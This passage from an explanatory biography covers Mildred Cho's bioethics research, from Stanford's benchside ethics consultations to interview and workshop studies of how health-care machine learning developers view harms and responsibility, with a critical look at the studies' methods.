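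Their most philosophical worry was that the public would take a minimal genome as proof that life is nothing more than DNA, and would value life less. They also expected people to use that idea in arguments about when human life begins, which a list of bacterial genes can't settle. A critical reply, *Playing God, Carefully*, calls this worry "fear of mechanism". The criticism is partly fair, because knowing how a bacterium works is no reason to value bacteria less, let alone people. However, Cho and her co-authors were predicting how the public would react, and people can draw a bad inference. Unusually for Cho, their paper had no data on whether people would.

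The technology arrived about a decade later, in a more limited form. In May 2010 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute announced that they had assembled a bacterial genome from scratch and used it to reprogram an existing organism, as Sanders reported in *In synthetic life, the can is as important as the Coke*. Knowing the sequence was not enough to create an organism, because they still needed a living cell to put the genome in. In 2016 the institute produced a stripped-down version with 473 genes.

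### Advice before an experiment begins

Stanford Medicine lists the minimal genome paper among the highlights of its research ethics consultations, in which ethicists advise scientists on studies they are planning or carrying out. Cho and five colleagues described these consultations in *Strangers at the Benchside* (2008). The title plays on *Strangers at the Bedside*, David Rothman's history of how outsiders such as lawyers and ethicists came to influence medical decisions. Hospitals began setting up ethics consultation services for doctors and patients in the 1980s, and Cho's group wanted to offer laboratory scientists a similar service. "A lot of scientists don't really see ethics as a part of their job," she told *Nature*, as quoted in Bioethics Today's *Benchside Ethics Superheroes at Stanford*.

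Stanford Medicine's *Benchside Ethics Consultation Service (BECS) Consultation Procedure* (2009) describes how a consultation works. A scientist contacts a member of the team, who records the subject of the research and the reason for the request. If the question is simple, that person answers it on the spot. Otherwise the core team meets. In 2009 its members were Cho, David Magnus, the law professor Hank Greely and Sally Tobin. The team brings in an outside expert if it lacks the necessary knowledge. Within 48 hours of the consultation, the scientist receives a written report that describes the ethical and social issues and, where appropriate, recommends what to do. The service still works in much the same way in 2026, with a one-hour meeting and a confidential report.

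An institutional review board, the committee that must approve research on human subjects, can refuse permission, and it applies federal rules that mainly protect study participants. The consultants have no such power, but they can discuss anything. In a 2012 commentary described by Ipaktchian (2012), Magnus, Cho and their co-authors pointed out that animal research and broad risks to society can fall outside a review board's authority. For example, a scientist who wants to transplant human brain cells into mice might ask whether the animals could develop anything like human awareness. A board that protects human participants has no obvious reason to consider that question. Scientists can also talk to the consultants before writing a proposal, when the design is still easy to change.

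Some commentators on the 2008 article assumed that the service dealt only with clinical research. Cho, Tobin and colleagues rejected this in their *Response to open peer commentaries*. The service began as part of CIRGE, Cho's genetics and ethics center, with money from NIH and the Department of Energy, according to Stanford Medicine's *Benchside Ethics Consultation Service*.

Consultations seem to change research. Cho, Tobin and colleagues (2008) reported in *Research Ethics Consultation* that their consultations had led to changes in study designs, consent forms, grant applications and university policies, and that scientists especially valued concrete recommendations. This was a preliminary evaluation by the people who ran the service, and scientists who volunteer for advice are likely to be receptive to it. More than half of the similar services at other institutions that answered a 2010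 survey had completed no consultations in the previous year, compared with only four in a 2021 survey, *Current landscape of research ethics consultation services*, but the overall numbers of consultations in the two surveys didn't differ significantly.

The main objection is that advisers who work this closely with scientists may stop being independent. The bioethicist Carl Elliott has made this argument about ethicists paid by the companies whose practices they assess. A consultant who wants to be hired again has a reason to find the project acceptable, and if the work is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether this influenced the advice. A university service has a weaker version of the problem, because the ethicist and the scientist share an employer and may need each other's goodwill. *Strangers at the Benchside* itself listed conflicts of interest among the questions such services had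 yet to resolve.

One reply is that Stanford charges researchers no fee, so the consultants don't lose income by giving unwelcome advice. They also can't approve a study, so a scientist with a favorable report still has to go through the review board. And an ethicist who keeps a distance from researchers may learn about an experiment only after it is finished. Cho later applied the same idea, raising ethical questions early, to people who build machine learning tools.

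These answers address concerns about payment better than concerns about loyalty. Several of the consultations that Stanford highlights led to joint papers. One paper, from 2020, was about sensors that use artificial intelligence to monitor hospital rooms. Its authors included Cho, Magnus and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who was helping to develop the technology. A co-author has a stake in the project's reputation that an outside critic lacks. But a published paper at least lets other people judge the advice, which they can't do with a confidential report.

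## How Cho came to study machine learning in health care, and what the studies found

Before Cho studied machine learning, she co-authored *Anticipating uncertainty and irrevocable decisions* (Char, Lee and colleagues, 2018), an interview study of 34 clinicians who treated critically ill children with heart disease. The clinicians only partly understood the results of whole-genome sequencing, which reads nearly all of a patient's DNA, and they doubted its accuracy. They still used the results to justify withdrawing care or declaring it futile, and this caused them moral distress.

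That year Danton Char, the study's first author, also published an article on the ethics of machine learning in the *New England Journal of Medicine* with Nigam Shah and David Magnus. Cho did not co-write that article, but she was working with Char and Magnus, and in 2018 she received a grant to study machine learning. Their interest probably influenced hers. She may also have seen a similarity to sequencing, because a doctor may have as much trouble judging a risk score from opaque software as judging a sequencing result. Both explanations are inferences, since Cho gives no personal reasons in her papers on machine learning.

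### The grant, the market and the hospital room

The grant came from the Greenwall Foundation, according to the foundation's *Making a Difference in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. It was for research into what hinders the development of safe and ethical machine learning. The reasoning, according to the foundation's *Identifying Potential Barriers to and Enablers of Development of Ethical Machine Learning*, was that many of the people now building medical software are new to health care and may not recognize its ethical problems. NIH also paid for some of the work. The letters "HG" in the grant number mean that the money came from the genome institute, which remained Cho's main funder after she changed subjects.

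Her team started by finding out who was selling predictive tools. For *A Typology of Existing Machine Learning–Based Predictive Analytic Tools*, Nichol, Batten and colleagues (2021) searched news, research and job databases for products that made predictions from patients' electronic records and whose makers promised to improve care while cutting costs. They found 106 products from 96 organizations, most of them software companies. Sixty-two products predicted the onset or course of a disease, 38 predicted costs or use of services, and 33 predicted hospital admissions or readmissions, with many doing more than one of these.

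The buyers had mixed motives. Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, pays hospitals less if too many patients return within 30 days, so a hospital might buy a readmission tool to protect its income as well as its patients. One company marketed its product as a way to identify people likely to be "overmedicalized during the last 6-12 months of life". Such a tool could spare a dying patient useless treatment, but it could also save an insurer money on treatment that the patient wanted.

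Only 15 of the 96 organizations had a chief executive with a clinical degree, and 34 had no clinician among their top executives or on their board. Nichol and colleagues took this as a reason to doubt that the industry could regulate itself. This is fairly weak evidence, because a company can employ clinicians in less senior roles, where they may have more influence on the product. The team also relied on marketing text, so it couldn't tell whether the tools worked or how often hospitals used them.

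Cho was one of 12 people who wrote *Ethical issues in using ambient intelligence in health-care settings* (Martinez-Martin, Luo and colleagues, 2020), the paper on hospital sensors that grew out of a research ethics consultation. Its examples of what such sensors can detect include a frail patient getting out of bed and a doctor who hasn't washed their hands. The sensors also record nurses and visitors, who may not have agreed to it. Thermal cameras would hide people's faces, but they might also miss the movements that the software needs to recognize.

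Researchers have to make choices like this one when they design the system. Martinez-Martin and colleagues therefore wanted developers to go beyond lists of ethical principles and build regular ethical discussion into the design process. In later studies, Cho examined whether developers were ready to do that.

### What developers knew about the harms

Nichol, Sankar and colleagues (2023), in *Developer Perspectives on Potential Harms of Machine Learning Predictive Analytics*, interviewed 40 developers at 15 US organizations chosen from the 96 in the earlier survey. "Developer" means anyone who builds a machine learning tool, including data scientists, software engineers and their managers. The team recruited them between July 2019 and July 2020, mostly through LinkedIn, and 40 of the 76 people it contacted agreed to take part. Of those interviewed, 16 were senior managers and 14 had an advanced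 degree related to health.

The developers described many possible harms. A tool might expose private information, leave a sick patient untreated by wrongly labeling them as low risk, or treat some social groups worse than others. Several developers knew of a widely used program that had directed care away from Black patients because it used past health costs as a measure of need. Patients who had received too little care had low costs, so the program underestimated their need. The developers also worried about the health system as a whole. Doctors could lose skills they no longer practiced or start to ignore constant alarms, and hospitals could waste money on tools that didn't help.

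They blamed some of these harms on the technology. Even a model's builders often can't explain its predictions, and a model trained at one hospital may fail at another with different patients. Other problems came from medical records, which are scattered across systems and follow few common standards. One developer warned of discovering too late that "you've just overfitted a model to a big pile of garbage", meaning that the software had learned the quirks of bad data.

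The developers also saw a clash between the technology industry and medicine. Software companies tend to accept failure as a normal part of innovation, and one developer called this tolerance "antithetical to medicine". Another pointed out that a mistake in health care could kill someone, whereas a mistake elsewhere might mean someone's Uber didn't arrive. The developers also thought hype made the tools seem more ready for use than they were.

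Some interviewees described ways to reduce the risks, such as keeping clinicians involved throughout the design or accepting a less accurate model that colleagues could inspect. The study can't show how common these views were among developers in general, because it was designed to collect a range of opinions and most interviewees worked for private companies. The interviews also took place more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, so the findings may not apply to people who now build medical tools on large language models.

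### Passing responsibility along

The same interviews provided the material for a second paper about responsibility. The interviewers hadn't asked about it directly, but many developers brought it up. Nichol, Halley and colleagues (2022), in *Not in my AI*, sorted the remarks that minimized either the harm or the developer's part in it into eight kinds:

- The harms are no different from those in other fields, such as finance.
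- Medicine without machine learning is worse.
- The benefits justify the risks.
- Other kinds of AI are risky, but not the kind I build.
- The clinician makes the decision.
- The problem is how other people use the product.
- It isn't my job, or I lack the expertise.
- Regulation will prevent the harm.

Some of these can be good arguments. A tool that makes mistakes may still be better than a tired doctor, and a clinician often makes the final decision. The arguments become excuses when nobody checks whether they are true. For example, a developer who relies on clinicians to catch errors ought to know whether clinicians have the time and information to do it.

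Other developers accepted responsibility. One gave the example of software that decides whether to pay insurance claims. Its designers must choose between rejecting some valid claims and paying some invalid ones. The developer preferred to err toward paying, and said that clients often didn't understand this choice, so the data scientist had "tremendous powers". Another had helped steer a separate team away from building a model to predict costs. But few described taking such action, perhaps because they didn't know how or felt they had no power.

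Nichol and colleagues report almost no overlap between the developers who distanced themselves from harm and those who accepted responsibility. Their own examples suggest that the two groups were less distinct. They quote eight people to illustrate the eight kinds of distancing, and two of those people also appear in their discussion of moral awareness. A later analysis of the same interviews found that 70% of the developers said something showing moral engagement, although most of these remarks showed only awareness of a moral issue.

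Cho gave a blunter account in Stanford Medicine's *Adding ethics to the mix when developing health care AI*. She had expected developers to be less aware of the risks than they were. But when she asked what should be done, they tended to say it was up to their bosses, their companies, the hospitals or the doctors. The phrase she heard most often was "at the end of the day", as in "at the end of the day, this is a business".

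That phrase appears twice in the published quotations, both times from people who sounded uneasy. One said that helping people was the whole point of the work, then admitted that "at the end of the day" the company sold its products to other businesses. The other disapproved of certain uses of the data but thought a company would do what it wanted. These developers seem to have felt more trapped than indifferent, and an ethics lesson may not help someone in that position much.

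### The sepsis example

Cho has also argued that medical AI lacks standards for judging the quality of data. One case that shows the need for them is a program that scientists at Duke University Hospital built to identify children at risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Stanford Medicine reported that the program took longer to flag Latino children than white children. Doctors had been slower to diagnose sepsis in Latino children, so the training data made it look as if these children developed it later or less often, and the program learned that pattern.

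An ordinary accuracy test could easily miss this. If developers compare the program's warnings with the times of doctors' diagnoses, a late warning for a Latino child will look correct, because the doctor was late too. Someone has to ask how the diagnosis got into the record and whether it came equally fast for everyone. A data standard could require developers to answer those questions before they train the model, however ethically sensitive they were.

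### Three versions of a diabetes project

By the 2020s many organizations had published ethical principles for AI, but there was little sign that these principles changed what developers did. Researchers call this the principles-to-practice gap. Nichol and colleagues noted an experiment in which asking people to consider a professional code of ethics when making software design decisions had no observable effect.

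den Braven, Nichol and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning for precision medicine*, tested a way to narrow the gap. Cho was a co-author and had begun the sessions as a pilot program in 2022. They used imagine-self framing, which asks people to picture themselves as the person affected by a decision. The team suspected that direct questions about ethics would produce shallow or flattering answers, so it gave developers a design job and listened to what they talked about.

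Twenty developers took part, in five groups of four. All worked in health care and used electronic records, and 15 were men. Each group met on Zoom for 90 minutes and used a shared online whiteboard. For each task, the developers wrote each idea on a separate virtual sticky note and then arranged the notes into a plan.

The first task was to plan a research project on why people with prediabetes develop diabetes. The second was to design a machine learning tool for a health system that wanted to address the same problem. The third repeated the second but added that the developers received their health care from that system. The research team then coded all 370 notes by subject. A note could count under several subjects, so the percentages in a column can add up to more than 100.

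| Subject of note | Research project (153 notes) | Health system's tool (138) | Own health system's tool (79) | Published effect size | Effect size over all 370 notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the problem | 68.0% | 67.4% | 22.8% | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Data work | 40.5% | 20.3% | 19.0% | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Implementation | 7.2% | 18.8% | 21.5% | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Stakeholders | 3.9% | 15.9% | 65.8% | 0.77 | 0.57 |
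| Social and ethical issues | 3.3% | 7.2% | 29.1% | 0.69 | 0.33 |

In the first task, 12 of the 20 developers talked about patients mainly as sources of data, and only one imagined being a patient. In the third task, ten imagined being a patient. They asked what their own doctor would think of the tool, whether it would lengthen waiting times, and what would happen if an automatic diagnosis was wrong. One developer admitted to forgetting "some human aspects" after a couple of months of working with data.

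### How much the exercise proves

The effect sizes in the table are values of Cramér's V, which runs from 0, when a subject's share of the notes is the same in every task, to 1, when the task completely determines whether a note is on that subject. The correct calculation includes both the notes on a subject and the notes not on it, but all five published values match a calculation that uses only the notes on each subject. For social and ethical issues, that calculation uses 38 notes instead of 370.

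The correct values for the two main results are considerably smaller, though the shift toward stakeholders is still large. The drop in notes about framing the problem is slightly bigger than the rise in notes about social and ethical issues. These changes are still statistically significant by the usual test, but that test assumes that the notes are independent, and these came from 20 people who discussed them in groups.

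A bigger weakness is that every group did the tasks in the same order, a limitation den Braven and colleagues acknowledge. By the third task, the developers had planned a diabetes project twice and had less need to define the problem again. They may have turned to patients only because they had already covered the data. Notes about stakeholders had risen from 6 to 22 between the first two tasks, before anyone asked the developers to imagine themselves as patients.

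Repetition probably doesn't explain everything. The developers wrote far fewer notes in the third task than in the second, yet the number about social and ethical issues rose from 10 to 23. The obvious reason is the new sentence about their own health care. But that sentence also more or less told them to think about patients, so it is hard to know whether developers who wrote notes about patients had learned anything or just followed the instruction. The rise in social and ethical notes is more informative because the prompt didn't mention fairness or backup plans.

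A fairer test would compare groups that received the extra sentence with groups that did the health system task twice without it. It would also help to ask other groups to imagine a patient who isn't like them. Developers have good jobs and presumably good insurance, so a tool that suits them may not suit a patient who struggles to pay for a visit. One participant called being a patient "a major conflict of interest", because personal priorities could bias the model, and proposed giving extra attention to fairness and to populations "not similar to me".

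It is also unknown whether the exercise leads to better software. The projects were hypothetical, the developers hadn't worked together before, and the researchers followed no actual product. One encouraging anecdote comes from Peter Washington, who took part as a Stanford graduate student and now runs a digital health laboratory at the University of Hawaii. He told Stanford Medicine that he teaches lessons from Cho and her colleagues in his computer science classes. He also said that a few lines of code can check whether a model works less well for some groups, but that few teams run this check routinely. Whether developers run it after the exercise would be a better measure of success than what they write on sticky notes. Cho hopes to try the training in workplaces, with software that the participants are building.

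### Whether developers should carry the duty

One objection to all this is that it trains the wrong people. A junior data scientist can't delay a product launch, choose the customers or stop an insurer from misusing a model, but the company can, and a regulator can force it to. If a company trains its staff in ethics while rewarding them only for speed and sales, the training may mainly shift the blame onto them.

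Cho partly agrees, telling Stanford Medicine that the companies and the health systems using their tools have to take responsibility, and that it is "hard to completely pin responsibility on developers" for what happens after release. In *Not in my AI*, Nichol and colleagues wrote that their findings support the case for government regulation, and suggested that companies could give developers more say over design decisions with ethical consequences. According to the Greenwall Foundation, the team's later recommendations include teaching ethics within computer science courses and rewarding leaders who set a good example.

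Still, some decisions are too small or too technical for anyone but the developer to notice. A regulator may never learn, for example, that a claims program could have used a different cutoff. Cho's reason for training developers is strongest for choices like that one and much weaker for decisions about what to sell and to whom.

US regulation leaves a lot to the companies. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has traditionally reviewed medical devices as finished products, an approach poorly suited to software that keeps changing. In a pilot program, the FDA tried assessing the company instead, looking for a "culture of quality and organizational excellence". It has since issued recommendations on how companies can plan updates to AI devices in advance, and in January 2025 it published draft guidance on managing such devices throughout their life. But only a fairly small share of predictive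 tools count as medical devices, as Nichol and colleagues pointed out, so most of the products in Cho's studies fall outside these rules.

In February 2026 den Braven and colleagues wrote that American developers were largely left to regulate themselves after the federal government rolled back its mandates for responsible AI. Yet some of the developers interviewed were counting on regulation to prevent harm, though few knew much about the rules. The regulator's approach, meanwhile, depended partly on developers to prevent harm themselves.

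### Deliberate misuse

Most of Cho's work on AI concerns unintended harm, but she and 21 co-authors also wrote a paper on deliberate misuse, *Toward a framework for risk mitigation of potential misuse of artificial intelligence* (Trotsyuk, Waeiss and colleagues, 2024). The dangers it covers include biological weapons and surveillance by authoritarian governments. For example, someone could use a drug-discovery system to look for poisons, or hospital sensors to track people.

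They propose that researchers start with existing ethical guidelines and regulations, then look for ready-made technical safeguards, and then design their own. If the risks still outweigh the benefits, researchers should find another way to answer their question or, if necessary, choose a different question. This last step would be hard for a scientist who has already won a grant for the project.

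Stanford HAI, the university's institute for artificial intelligence, described the project as a collaboration among scientists, ethicists and policymakers from several institutions. The paper has so many authors that it is only a rough guide to Cho's own opinions. As a co-author, though, she was willing to endorse giving up a line of research when nothing else makes it safe enough, a stronger demand than any she has made of the developers she interviewed.
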